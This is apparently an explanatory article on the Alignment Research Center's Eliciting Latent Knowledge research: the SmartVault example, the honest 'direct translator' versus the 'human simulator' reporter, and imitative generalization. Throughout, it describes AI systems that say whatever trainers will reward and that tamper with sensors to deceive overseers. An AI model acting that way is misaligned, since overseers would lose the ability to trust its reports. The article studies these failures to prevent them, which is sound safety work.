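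A commenter objected that ideas that work on simple examples may not work in practice. Christiano replied that no idea had yet survived all the simple examples, so plenty of quick progress was possible before this became a problem. He suspected that an algorithm that did survive them would have roughly the right shape.

Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works, meaning that nobody can think of a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. In the question session he said "50-50" and called this his biggest disagreement with the people around him, who mostly doubted it would happen but were glad he was trying.

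The estimate rests on what he called "a soup of optimistic intuitions". Ten years earlier the project had seemed much harder to him, and since then he had found a way forward several times when he was stuck. Problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end either in a solution or in a clear understanding of why there isn't one. Modern machine learning is largely based on simple algorithms that look good on paper and work well at scale, so he thought alignment might rest on such algorithms too. Christiano said it would be crazy to be confident because of these intuitions, but he thought they were enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

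He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experiments would matter, so he wanted people to work on theory and experiments at the same time. Even a successful theory would leave important quantities to measure. For example, it might show that the safe method needs only a limited amount more resources than the unsafe one, but developers would still need to know whether it needs 1.01 times as many or 101 times as many. He expected that there would eventually be far more practical work than theoretical work.

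### Objections to the method

Christiano's original post described egregious misalignment as "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that developers should be able to avoid no matter how the facts turned out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, found this description bizarre because he regards such misalignment as the default result of optimizing for almost anything. He wrote that nobody could yet describe a training method that avoids the problem in enough detail for an ordinary engineer to start programming it. A newcomer reading Christiano's description might instead conclude that an AI system becomes dangerous only if somebody adds unusual code to it.

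Christiano changed the wording but defended the idea with an analogy. Suppose that unzipping a malicious file makes a computer record everything its owner types and send it to a stranger. In a sense, this happens by default if programmers take no precautions. But it is a strange and extreme way for an unzipping program to fail, and programmers should be able to prevent it without first settling every question about how compression works. He felt similarly about an AI system that looks for ingenious ways to kill the people who wrote it.

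Another commenter compared AI systems to bridges. Most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet newly built bridges hardly ever do. The comparison is weak, because engineers already know how to design a bridge that stays up, and nobody knew how to do the same for a very capable AI system. Christiano had no intuition that a bridge should be able to stand in the worst case. His optimism about AI therefore rests on a feeling that this particular failure is preventable, which Yudkowsky does not share. The disagreement affects the builder's chance of winning, but not whether the game is worth playing. Christiano thought they disagreed more about whether developers could get by with improvised methods until early AI systems had completely changed the situation, which he considered much more likely than Yudkowsky did.

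Wei Dai said the history of cryptography had made him more pessimistic, and asked why it had not done the same for Christiano. Attackers have broken cryptographic systems that came with security proofs. Alignment researchers who rely on arguments about what could go wrong might be just as mistaken.

Christiano replied that the gaps in these proofs are usually easy to see. He expected that for almost any real system with a security proof, someone with his background could quickly describe attacks the proof didn't cover. He thought such weaknesses survive mainly because people don't care enough about security to deal with them. He suggested SSH, a widely used protocol for remote login, as a test case, and guessed that researchers already knew of an important gap between its security proof and the software in use. He also doubted how far the comparison went, since cryptographers face attackers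 who already exist, whereas alignment researchers are trying not to create one.

These were guesses that Christiano had not checked against the cases Dai had in mind. He said he might become more pessimistic if he went through examples of analyses that had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. Dai's question is important to the worst-case method because its stopping rule depends on people being able to think of the failures that matter. Christiano would not rely on that rule alone before using a system whose failure could be catastrophic. He would also want proofs of its key properties where possible, tests on inputs chosen to make it fail, and versions trained under deliberately bad conditions.

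Many people also complain that the models in Christiano's stories are unrealistic. These models simulate physics atom by atom or reason from a fixed list of axioms, and real neural networks do neither. Christiano agrees that real networks will be messier, but he expects powerful ones to take many steps that resemble logical deduction or physical simulation. He also doubts that a method that fails on simple thinking will succeed on complicated thinking. He had seen no proposal that works because a model is complicated. In a larger and messier model, people are more likely to find some part they can understand, but less likely to understand every part.

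This is a good reason to take the simple cases seriously, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. ARC accepts that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. A breaker's story can show that a training method isn't guaranteed to work, but the method might still work on every model anyone builds. Only experiments on real models can show how likely that is.

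## The problem ARC set: a reporter that is honest and one that predicts human answers

When a model uses facts that its trainers cannot check, the obvious remedy is to train it to answer questions. The trainers reward correct answers to the questions they can check, and hope the model will be just as truthful about everything else. Christiano had mostly avoided this approach, because a model could answer perfectly in training by learning to say whatever people would believe. He described the danger in 2020 and gave it new names in mid-2021. That December it became the central difficulty in ARC's report on ELK.

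### Answers that score well

In his 2020 version, Christiano returns to the model he called M, which predicts what Alice will say. A related model, M*, would also describe in words how M represents her thoughts. Training will produce the extra parts M* needs only if they lower the loss.

The trainers could therefore reward answers about Alice's thoughts that sound plausible and fit together. M would fail this test, since it makes up credible stories no more readily than it tells the truth. But a model that Christiano named BAD would pass. When someone asks whether Alice is happy, BAD gives whichever answer it predicts will get the lowest loss. Christiano called this the instrumental policy, because the model answers well only as a means to a low loss.

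BAD is easy to build from M. The trainers can see which answers they reward, so this is accessible information that M can already predict. BAD only has to replace one question with another, whereas M* has to learn how to describe thoughts. While M is weak, BAD may do badly because it cannot predict its trainers well. Christiano expected BAD to score at least as well as M* by the time M reached human level, since BAD can always give the honest answer when honesty scores best. If the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to the trainers, BAD will score better.

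A different loss function would not remove the problem, because BAD aims at whatever the trainers measure.

### The intended and the instrumental policy

In mid-2021 Christiano examined the simplest form of the approach, which he called the naive training strategy. Developers train one AI system to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. In training, they ask it only questions that people can answer reliably.

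Suppose the system works out that executives of two companies have been talking for a month, so it expects a merger and buys shares in one of the companies. If the system follows what Christiano called the intended policy, it will tell its owner about the expected merger and the talks. It has to answer questions using the same knowledge it uses to trade, but it doesn't have to explain why it bought the shares. If it follows the instrumental policy, it will mention the talks only when that answer would score well.

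Christiano studied this strategy partly because many people were relying on something like it. After seven years of conversations, he had the impression that a large share of the machine learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected capable models to generalize honestly. Many alignment researchers thought the whole project was hopeless. Christiano wanted to find the simplest case in which the strategy failed before deciding that the problem was hard. He also came to think that imitative generalization would sometimes need a neural network to translate a model's thinking into human language, which would raise the same difficulty.

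Christiano saw two main reasons why training might favour the instrumental policy. First, people make mistakes in the training answers, and a system that predicts human answers will reproduce them. Second, the instrumental policy may be simpler. In his example, which uses made-up figures, describing everything the system knows about the world takes a trillion bits, or binary digits. The honest policy takes another 10,000 bits, because it needs rules for putting that knowledge into words. The instrumental policy takes only another 1,000, because the system already knows a lot about people and only has to pick out what they would write down. If a learning method treats each extra bit as making a rule half as likely, it favours the instrumental policy by a factor of 2 to the power of 9,000.

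Christiano sketched an algorithm that might cancel this advantage, but soon described a case it did not seem to handle. A system may represent the world in different terms from people, so it would have to translate before it could answer questions. The simplest way to translate might be to generate a video of what will happen and then predict what a person would conclude from watching it. The answers would be wrong whenever the video was misleading. This problem could arise even if the system had no other reason to model people, and it became the main case in ARC's report.

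### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) replaced the example of Alice's thoughts with one about a diamond. Everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be missing from a room, whereas philosophers can argue about what it means for Alice to be happy. The diamond sits in the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and of devices that can act on the room. Its owner can watch through a camera but cannot work the devices well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. The system has the three parts of the unaligned benchmark: a model that forecasts the camera footage (the "predictor"), a model of people's ratings, and a planner. A fourth part, the reporter, answers questions about what is happening in the vault.

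Without the reporter, the system fails in the same way as the benchmark. The planner may find actions that replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a crude version in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The system may choose a plan that lets the thief succeed, because that plan is rated as highly as one that protects the diamond and may be easier to carry out.

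The owner could install more cameras and point them at one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it, because it may stop working once the plans become sophisticated enough, and it leaves the owner in an arms race against their own security system. A guard who visits the vault is only another sensor, and in the worst case the system could incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report itself.

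The reporter is meant to end the arms race by using information the predictor already has. If the predictor forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken it, the predictor must somehow have accounted for the tampering. The reporter is an extra output of the same neural network, so it has access to that information. The owner asks the reporter whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and rejects any plan for which the answer is no, without needing to understand how the tampering would work.

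The baseline strategy is to train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI system operates the vault and people can tell what happened from the footage and the actions. Sometimes the system tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. The reporter learns to give the same answers as the people, and its developers hope it will stay honest when a stronger system makes plans that nobody can follow. This hope is reasonable because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to translate what the predictor has understood.

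### How each reporter computes an answer

To test this hope, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram in which an arrow from one fact to another means that the second depends on the first. The net gives the probability of each fact for every combination of the facts that point to it. Someone who observes some of the facts can use the net to calculate how likely the others are.

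Suppose a person believes that thieves take the diamond on one night in 100, and that one successful thief in 1,000 leaves a perfect fake picture on the camera. In this person's net, "theft" has an arrow to "fake picture", and both have arrows to "what the video shows". Out of 100,000 nights, the diamond is safe and visible on 99,000. Thieves take it on the other 1,000, and on one of those nights the video still shows a diamond. If the person sees a diamond on the video, they should therefore put the chance of theft at 1 in 99,001.

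The predictor has a different and much larger net. It takes in the first part of the video and the proposed actions, calculates how likely everything else is, and forecasts the rest of the video. Suppose it models the vault's machinery well enough to calculate a 95% chance that these actions will put a screen in front of the lens while a thief takes the diamond. The forecast video still shows a diamond. The person sees the same list of actions but doesn't understand it, so their estimate stays at 1 in 99,001.

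One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The predictor might record what is at each point in space separately, while a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The direct translator finds the points where the predictor places the diamond and checks which of these descriptions fits. In the example, it reports that the diamond is probably gone.

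Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and calculates what a person would conclude from them. In the example, it reports that the diamond is almost certainly safe.

Christiano had already written the two calculations as formulas earlier that year. Let *v* be the video, *q* the question, P(*v*) what a person would believe after seeing the video, and P′(*v*) what the AI system believes. Let *c* be the translation from the system's terms into human ones. Then:

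honest answer = Answer(*q*, *c*(P′(*v*)))

human answer = Answer(*q*, P(*v*))

The honest answer needs *c*, the translation between the two nets, which may be very complicated. *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement that accompanied the report, identifies learning this translation as the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues admit they cannot say exactly what the translation should be in general, or even why one should always exist. They expect one to exist because both nets predict the same world well.

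They also give an example in which the translation is exact. The Game of Life is a grid of squares, each alive or dead, that changes by three fixed rules. The predictor models every square, but people see only how many squares are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. People explain the changing counts with objects such as a "D", which has a size of five and moves diagonally. Each object is a particular pattern of squares. To find the probability that a D is at some place, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the predictor's possible histories that have the D pattern there. The human simulator works out the counts people would see and calculates what they would infer from them.

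The human simulator in ARC's report differs slightly from the instrumental policy in the earlier posts. Christiano had mainly been thinking of a system that reuses a model of people it already needs for other purposes, and keeping that model away from the reporter might prevent this. The human simulator contains its own model of how people reason, so that remedy would not help. This version also applies to predictors that have nothing to do with people.

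### What the training scores reveal

Suppose the developers train the reporter on 100 videos in which a person can tell what happened, each with the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" The direct translator, which reports what happened, and the human simulator, which reports what people believe, both answer all 100 correctly. Now suppose people label two videos wrongly because a reflection looks like a diamond. The direct translator's score drops to 98, but the human simulator makes the same mistakes and still scores 100.

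| Test | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clear videos, all labelled correctly | 100 | 100 |
| The same videos, two labelled wrongly | 98 | 100 |
| A new video with undetectable tampering, diamond gone | "No", which is true | "Yes", which is false |

The mistakes help the human simulator only if they follow a pattern, as they do with the reflection, because the simulator can't predict random slips. But even a few systematic mistakes matter. Astral Codex Ten points out that if someone trains a language model on a list of true and false answers and marks one of them wrongly, the rule "say what the questioner believes" still fits the whole list, but the rule "tell the truth" does not.

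Yudkowsky had earlier treated mistakes of this kind as a central obstacle for very capable AI systems. Christiano and colleagues set them aside for most of the report because they see several ways to deal with them. For example, developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another answer is better, and train an AI critic to point out how people might have been fooled. If the critic made people unsure about the two reflections, neither reporter would lose points and both would have perfect scores again.

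This could require extreme accuracy. If training takes 10,000 examples, the error rate must be well below 1 in 10,000, and Christiano and colleagues also consider rates as low as one in a billion. They do not think such confidence is extraordinary when an AI system helps people look for mistakes. That may be optimistic, because the reliability of that system would then matter just as much.

Christiano and colleagues leave labeling mistakes until later mainly because perfect labels would not solve the problem. With perfect labels, the honest reporter and the human simulator have the same loss, and gradient descent could find either one. They expect ordinary methods of discouraging needless complexity to rule out arbitrary reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". But the human simulator follows a natural rule, predicting what people would say, which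 may be simpler than honesty.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this point in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Training methods that judge an AI system only by its behaviour, using feedback on facts the developers can observe, cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. This is because a system that gives the answers people would judge to be true can do equally well. The theorem does not show that dishonesty is likely, and it does not cover methods that examine how a system computes its answers.

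The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals from a contest it ran in early 2022, gives an example of how the two reporters' answers can suddenly diverge. A robber repeatedly puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. On the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody can see it happen. The direct translator gives nearly the same report for the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator reports that the diamond is gone in each of the first nine attempts, but that it is safe in the tenth.

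The two reporters have remained a standard way to describe the problem. For instance, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from them and proposes training a language model for several levels of oversight, from poor to good, so that in use it will answer as if to an ideal evaluator.

### What it means for a model to know something

The complaint against the human simulator is that it gives a false answer when the model knows better. In 2019 Christiano had tried to define when an overseer knows everything that a computation knows. In the ELK report, he and his co-authors do without a definition. They give a list of features that together make a strong case that a model knows an answer is wrong. In the SmartVault, where the reporter says "yes" and the truth is "no", the features are these:

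1. The question is about something definite in the world, the diamond, and it has the same plain meaning here as it had in training.
2. The two answers are very different. An estimate of 60% when the truth is 61% would not count.
3. The diamond's presence has visible effects, and people roughly understand them.
4. The model understands how people use words such as "diamond" and "room". It would answer correctly in cases where people could find out the truth, if doing so lowered its loss.
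5. The diamond matters to the model's main task, so the best forecast would have been different if the diamond had stayed.
6. Something inside the model reliably tracks the diamond, and the model forecasts better because of it.
7. In this particular case, the forecast fits the real world better than it would fit a world where the diamond had stayed, and the same internal feature is the reason.

A forecast might satisfy the last condition by including faint pixel noise that comes from a screen and never from a real diamond. A person would not notice the noise, but the predictor could predict it correctly only by taking the screen into account.

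Christiano and colleagues do not claim that knowledge always has these features, or that anyone can test for them in an arbitrary model. The builder in ARC's game may still argue that a model with all of them didn't really know, and people then have to judge. Christiano and colleagues find this unsatisfying, but they argue that it does little harm for now because the methods they have examined fail in cases where nobody would doubt that the model knew. Finding a method whose failures are debatable would already be a lot of progress.

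This works well for rejecting training methods, since one clear failure is enough, but it is less useful for approving them. Developers who wanted to rely on a reporter would need some reason to think it had told them everything important the model knew, and they could not learn from a list of clear failures what reporting everything important would involve.

Friedl and colleagues later tried to define the problem precisely. They note that philosophers have no agreed theory of knowledge, and represent a system's beliefs as a model of what causes what. They also point out that the ELK report never specifies whom the latent knowledge is hidden from, and argue that "latent" should mean hidden from the person asking. For example, a drone may send its owner all its laser measurements of a room. The owner and the drone's AI system then have the same data, and neither observes the shapes of the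 objects directly. The AI system can estimate the shapes from the measurements, but the owner cannot interpret them. The owner also cannot reward correct answers about the shapes without knowing which ones are correct.

### Narrow elicitation

The report's goal is limited to what it calls narrow elicitation, which the Alignment Research Center summarises as honest answers to "straightforward" questions whose right answer is unambiguous and known to the model. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, the reporter must not say that the diamond is still there. If someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, people could reasonably disagree about whether it is the same diamond, and the report doesn't count either answer as a failure.

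The reporter also doesn't have to teach people new concepts. Suppose Alice asks Bob to pick a number from 1 to 10, and tiny machines in his brain make him say seven. People have no explanation for such a choice beyond chance, so the reporter may call it random. But suppose Alice asks for the capital of France, and a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that remembers such things. If he says "Paris", the reporter must not say that he learned it in school, because that ordinary explanation is false in this case.

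Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to distinguish cases where things are fine from cases where they only look fine. People who appear happy on camera may be happy, or they may be actors, robots or pictures on a screen. The reporter can describe the cause as something beyond human understanding, as long as it does not endorse the ordinary explanation when that explanation is wrong.

They think there is a good chance this would be enough to use powerful AI safely. If an AI system kept people safe and free to learn, their future selves could answer the hard questions about what they want. People would not need to answer borderline questions about whether someone was still alive and healthy, because something would already have gone wrong by the time such a question arose.

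Subtle manipulation is harder to deal with. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. A narrow reporter would not warn them, because nothing ever happens that they would recognise as wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many possible futures in which the person sees different advertisements. If the person comes to love paperclips in only one of them, that is a reason to distrust the result, even if nobody understands how the advertisement works. But the AI system would have to predict what would have happened if the marketer had chosen a different advertisement, and Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether a solution to ELK would provide those predictions.

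## Why better-informed overseers do not solve the problem

The human simulator does well in training because every label comes from a person who saw the same footage and actions that it sees. Labels from someone who knew more could expose it. Suppose a video fooled every viewer, but the developers had another way of knowing that the diamond was gone. The human simulator would answer wrongly and lose points, but the direct translator would not.

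In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues consider getting training labels from a person who did the tampering, from people who have learned more with the help of AI assistants, and from people who have adopted the best account of the world that a computer search can find. They assume that amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all work as hoped, and still conclude that a dishonest reporter could do well in training.

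### Labels from the person who tampered with the camera

A trusted person operates the vault by hand and tries to fool the people watching. Afterwards the operator, who knows what happened, labels the video.

Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. A viewer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and decides that nobody has touched the camera. If viewers pick three weaknesses at random, only 3% of them will check number 9. A reporter that imitates a typical viewer will therefore say that the diamond is safe, which is a mistake according to the operator's label. The direct translator does better, losing points only when the operator has fooled the predictor as well.

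But any viewer could still follow the operator's trick if someone explained it. A reporter could use ordinary human concepts and reason with them more thoroughly than people do, checking all 100 weaknesses every time. No practical amount of this reasoning would recover the text of a message the operator had encrypted, but the reporter only has to match the direct translator. When the predictor correctly forecasts the faked footage, it must have found the weakness that the operator used, and Christiano and colleagues argue that a reporter reasoning as well as it can would find it too. When the predictor misses the weakness, the direct translator also gets the answer wrong. No training example would then favor the direct translator.

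The two reporters give different answers when the AI system uses knowledge that people have no concept for. For example, the system might exploit an undiscovered fact about the physics of transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The direct translator would report the tampering, but a reporter limited to human concepts would not. Training that reporter to predict what a human operator would say doesn't help, because the operator could have found this attack only by luck and would be as surprised by the result as the viewers.

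### Labels from people with AI assistants

People who lack the concepts could try to learn them. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books and weighing arguments to running experiments. AI assistants could speed this up. Once people understood the new physics of transistors, an operator could carry out the memory attack on purpose and label the video correctly. A reporter that relied on the old human concepts would get that example wrong.

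Developers would need assistants they could trust, and amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling are meant to provide them. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods produce assistants that do science and describe the results as honestly as they can with the time and resources available. This assumption sets aside serious known problems, including long arguments whose flaws nobody can find. Christiano had spent years on such problems, but by 2021 he thought the most severe difficulties were those that would remain even if these were solved.

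The remaining problem is the effort required. Gradient descent makes whatever changes improve the predictor's forecasts, whereas people doing science make changes that they understand. There is no particular reason to expect the two processes to take the same effort to reach the same knowledge, and which takes less may depend on the kind of knowledge.

Suppose that training the predictor takes 1 unit of computation, and that teaching people everything it has learned would take the assistants 20 units. If a competitive method can use only 1.2 units in total, the assistants have 0.2 units left, one hundredth of what they need. These figures are invented, but the assistants would fall short whenever teaching takes much more computation than the limit leaves them.

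Christiano and colleagues illustrate the gap with AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Developers could train a more powerful successor to predict shapes, or a model that breaks the problem down and explains why a particular protein folds as it does. The second model might well cost far more. Christiano and colleagues imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks that make predictions about living things. People might then know nothing about these networks except that their predictions are good.

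In this case, the dishonest reporter reasons as well as it can with the best concepts that people and their assistants could develop within the budget. As far as anyone can tell, it answers every training question correctly. It fails when the vault's AI system tampers with the camera using scientific knowledge that people have not reached.

This step rules out amplification and debate, but it is supported by plausibility rather than measurement. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the builder could still win the round by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. They did not see how the builder would show this, or how to catch the breaker in a contradiction if the breaker denied that people could learn some fact by any experiment the builder suggested. The best reason to expect a gap between the two is Christiano's translation example,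 in which gradient descent learns a language far more efficiently than a tree of helpers could.

### Searching for knowledge that people can use

Imitative generalization is based on the idea that if gradient descent acquires knowledge so easily, people might be able to use a similar search to find knowledge for themselves. Christiano proposed it in 2020 as "learning the prior", about a month after his essay on inaccessible information. A prior is how plausible someone finds a claim before looking at the data. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later overview, Christiano thought neural networks generalize badly because they have the wrong prior, one that doesn't reflect what people believe.

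*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains the method with photographs of dogs. The developers have photos labelled by breed and want to label a new set. Every husky in the labelled photos stands on snow, but some of the new photos show huskies on grass. A network trained in the usual way may learn that a husky is any dog in a picture with a lot of white in the lower half. That rule fits the labelled photos perfectly, but people would find it absurd even if they had never heard of huskies.

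Imitative generalization uses this human judgment in the following way:

1. A search proposes an account, *z*, which in this example is a set of written instructions for recognising each breed.
2. People judge how plausible the instructions are before seeing how well they work.
3. People look at single photos from the labelled set and say how likely each label is if the instructions are true.
4. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, so that a computer can score far more instructions and photos than people have time for. The search keeps the instructions with the best score.
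5. People use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photos, and another model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

If *x* is a photo and *y* its label, the search looks for the *z* that maximizes

log prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where the sum runs over all the labelled photos. The prior and the probabilities are the people's own judgments. Suppose there are 100 labelled photos, and that people using either set of instructions would give each correct label a probability of 90%. Suppose also that they find the sensible instructions plausible at 1 in 100 and the ones about white pixels at 1 in 10,000. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

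| What the instructions say about huskies | Log prior | Log-probability of the 100 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −4.6 | −10.5 | −15.1 |
| A dog in a photo with many white pixels in the lower half | −9.2 | −10.5 | −19.7 |

The photos fit both descriptions equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior. If the models imitated people perfectly and *z* could express uncertainty, the result would be what people would believe after studying every photo and drawing the right conclusions.

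The method avoids amplification's difficulty with large datasets because nobody has to study more than one photo at a time. In the translation example, *z* could be a grammar and a dictionary. People would judge whether these looked like a plausible description of a language, then use them to predict one English sentence at a time.

The last model only has to imitate people on the same kind of photos it trained on, so it doesn't have to generalize from snow to grass. Its answers are therefore reliable on average, but it could still make rare, disastrous mistakes. One reader imagined a model that trains on *N* questions and then answers 10*N* more, with a 1 in 10*N* chance of giving a catastrophic answer each time. It would have about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that developers would need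 some other technique, such as searching for inputs that make the model fail. His proposal was meant to deal with the earlier problem that developers could not tell good answers from bad ones at all.

### Writing the account down

Barnes, who had worked on the method with Christiano at OpenAI, called it a research proposal rather than an algorithm. The main difficulty is how to represent *z*. It has to hold everything a neural network could learn, in a form that a computer can search and people can understand.

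Text is easy for people to read but hard to optimize, because gradient descent can't adjust a sentence slightly the way it adjusts a number. A text containing everything an image model knows would also be extremely long. Christiano at first imagined something like a library of facts and rules of thumb, with two AI systems debating what it implied and quoting short passages to a human judge. But some knowledge may be hard to express efficiently in words. People can look at pictures of dogs alongside the instructions, but Barnes thought it was much less clear how to help them follow instructions about protein folding.

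The alternative is to let *z* be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as a note that neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears. The network handles the parts of the task that are hard to put into words, and people use the notes to interpret it. Barnes compares this to helping a blind person label photos. Written instructions would have to describe how to find the edges of objects pixel by pixel, but the task becomes manageable if the person has a network that already detects floppy ears and fluffy coats.

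But the notes may be wrong. Someone could label the network's snow detector "husky detector", and the label would fit the photos just as well. People would have to notice from the network's structure that the supposed husky detector responds only to snow, not to ears, tail or coat. They should then find the note implausible and give that version of *z* a low prior. Barnes did not know what kind of notes would let people understand a network well enough to do this, or to use everything it had learned. The same question arises for microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, study what it has learned and let people act on that knowledge without using the network directly.

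Christiano later moved away from the idea of a vast library. A network's parameters already compress what it has learned from the data, so *z* only has to compete with the parameters and could be about the same size. But he suspected that a *z* able to compete would have to look a lot like the parameters, which people can't read.

### When the best account contains no diamonds

Christiano and colleagues again assume developers can overcome the technical problems. People, with AI assistants, adopt the best account that a search can find for about the cost of training the unaligned benchmark, then operate the vault and label the videos. If the search works as well as ordinary gradient descent, people gain knowledge they could not have gained through science within the budget. Their labels would expose a reporter limited to what science had found.

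The hope is that the new account will add to what people know without changing what they already understand. It might explain how transistors behave while keeping the ordinary meanings of "diamond" and "robber". In the worst case, the best account does not include the concepts of a diamond or a robber. This generalizes the problem with atoms that Christiano had described that spring.

Suppose an account in unfamiliar terms has a log prior of −500 and gives the data a log-probability of −2,000, so the scoring formula gives it a total of −2,500. Someone then adds a dictionary specifying which patterns in the account are diamonds. People give this dictionary a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so it lowers the log prior by 6.9. It doesn't improve the predictions, because the account already makes them without it. The total falls to −2,506.9, so the search drops the dictionary.

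In the Game of Life example, someone who adopts the three rules can predict the number of live squares better than people who think in terms of objects, but can no longer say where the D is. In the vault example, people who adopt a similar account can predict what the camera will show and still be unable to label a video by whether the diamond is there. The search might also produce an account that keeps the word "diamond" but changes its meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

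Christiano and colleagues do not think this makes ELK impossible. They compare the situation to humanity living in a simulation and being given its code and a computer to run it on. Working out the rules from inside might have taken people tens of thousands of years. With the code, they could watch it produce a picture of themselves walking and talking, and try to match parts of the code to familiar things. They might find the right match within a few years, and it might be obvious once they did.

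Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with this possibility and want to describe how people would recognise the right match for any account the breaker might give them. Nobody would have time to run the full procedure during training, but knowing that it would succeed might let developers design a loss that rewards the right reporter. Without such a description, people have an account that makes excellent predictions but no reliable way to work out what it implies about the diamond. They could train a reporter on labelled easy cases, but they might get a human simulator again.

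### Ontology identification

An ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues call one special case of ELK "ontology identification". In this case, the predictor draws conclusions from a probabilistic picture of the world that corresponds in some way to the human one, so the main difficulty is finding the correspondence.

Christiano came to this problem while thinking about a more ominous one, in which gradient descent produces a capable agent with goals of its own. He hoped that imitative generalization could extract what such an agent knew without building the agent. But the agent might have a goal that is simple in its own terms, such as one about what its sensors record. People who had all its knowledge in those terms still could not tell whether its proposed actions were dangerous.

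Christiano and colleagues give much of the credit for the problem to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had worked on it for years. The main difference is that earlier researchers often looked for a translation good enough to judge unfamiliar futures, while the ELK report requires only right answers in cases as plain as a faked camera picture.

The earliest paper on the subject that Christiano and colleagues know of proposed matching the states of one model with the states of another so that matched states develop in the same way. They argue that this method leads to the same mistake as the human simulator. Suppose the diamond is gone and the camera shows a fake picture. To people, the footage develops exactly as it would if the diamond were still there, so the method matches the true state with "diamond in the vault".

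Physics provides the simplest examples of an ontology mismatch. People may think in terms of solid objects and flowing liquids while a model represents only atoms. Christiano and colleagues find such examples useful but don't expect a mismatch of this kind. If one did arise, scientists might handle it unusually well, because they could trace how the model's structures make up the familiar ones.

A model might instead use broader concepts than people do. It could forecast events using unfamiliar laws about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual believes or wants. It should still predict what individuals say, and in principle its laws imply things about what those individuals believe. But predicting their words might be simpler for a reporter than working out those implications.

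Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which a model's thinking is neither more detailed nor broader than human thinking and may not contain anything that people would recognise as a concept. For example, a model might mix facts about the world with rules for how to think. Their evidence is that in 2021 researchers could recognise some of the structures inside language models, but much of what was inside made no sense to anyone. This supports the worry only weakly, because something that nobody has explained yet may still have a simple explanation. Christiano and colleagues accept that the models may mostly use human concepts, but they think that optimists may be failing to imagine the alternatives and that nobody knows enough to be confident.

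They are also unsure how much of ELK a solution would cover. Some predictors may do more than apply a fixed picture of the world. A predictor might work out which objects are in a room and then train a small model to simulate how they move. Some of the predictor's knowledge would then be inside that small model, and the reporter would have to solve ELK again to read it. The reporter might instead train an inner reporter that says what people would believe, which would bring back the human simulator at another level.

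Christiano and colleagues call this family of cases "learned optimization". They hoped that a solution to ontology identification could be applied again inside the predictor, but could not judge whether this would work before they had one. They were therefore very uncertain whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. They focused on ontology identification because it seemed the simplest case, and because they thought a solution to the other cases would probably build on a solution to this one.

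### What depends on staying competitive

The objection to the operator's labels holds however much computing power is available, because people can't label tampering they don't understand. But the objection to AI-assisted science depends entirely on how much is available. In the example above, developers who could use 21 units instead of 1.2 could train the predictor and also teach people everything it had learned, so they would not need imitative generalization or a translation for the account it finds.

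*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022) made this objection ("IDA" is another name for iterated amplification). Its writer had expected the ELK report to show a fundamental flaw in debate and amplification, but found only that they might need too much computation. The writer suggested spending the extra computation on a reporter strong enough to keep up with the vault's AI system, or using debate to choose the system's actions. In a comic scene, a yacht-party guest whose SmartVault has lost the diamond remembers refusing a debate-based vault at five times the price. A diamond owner has no reason to care whether someone else's vault was cheaper. The writer accepted that companies racing to build powerful AI might care about a competitor's lower costs, but still became more hopeful about debate and amplification.

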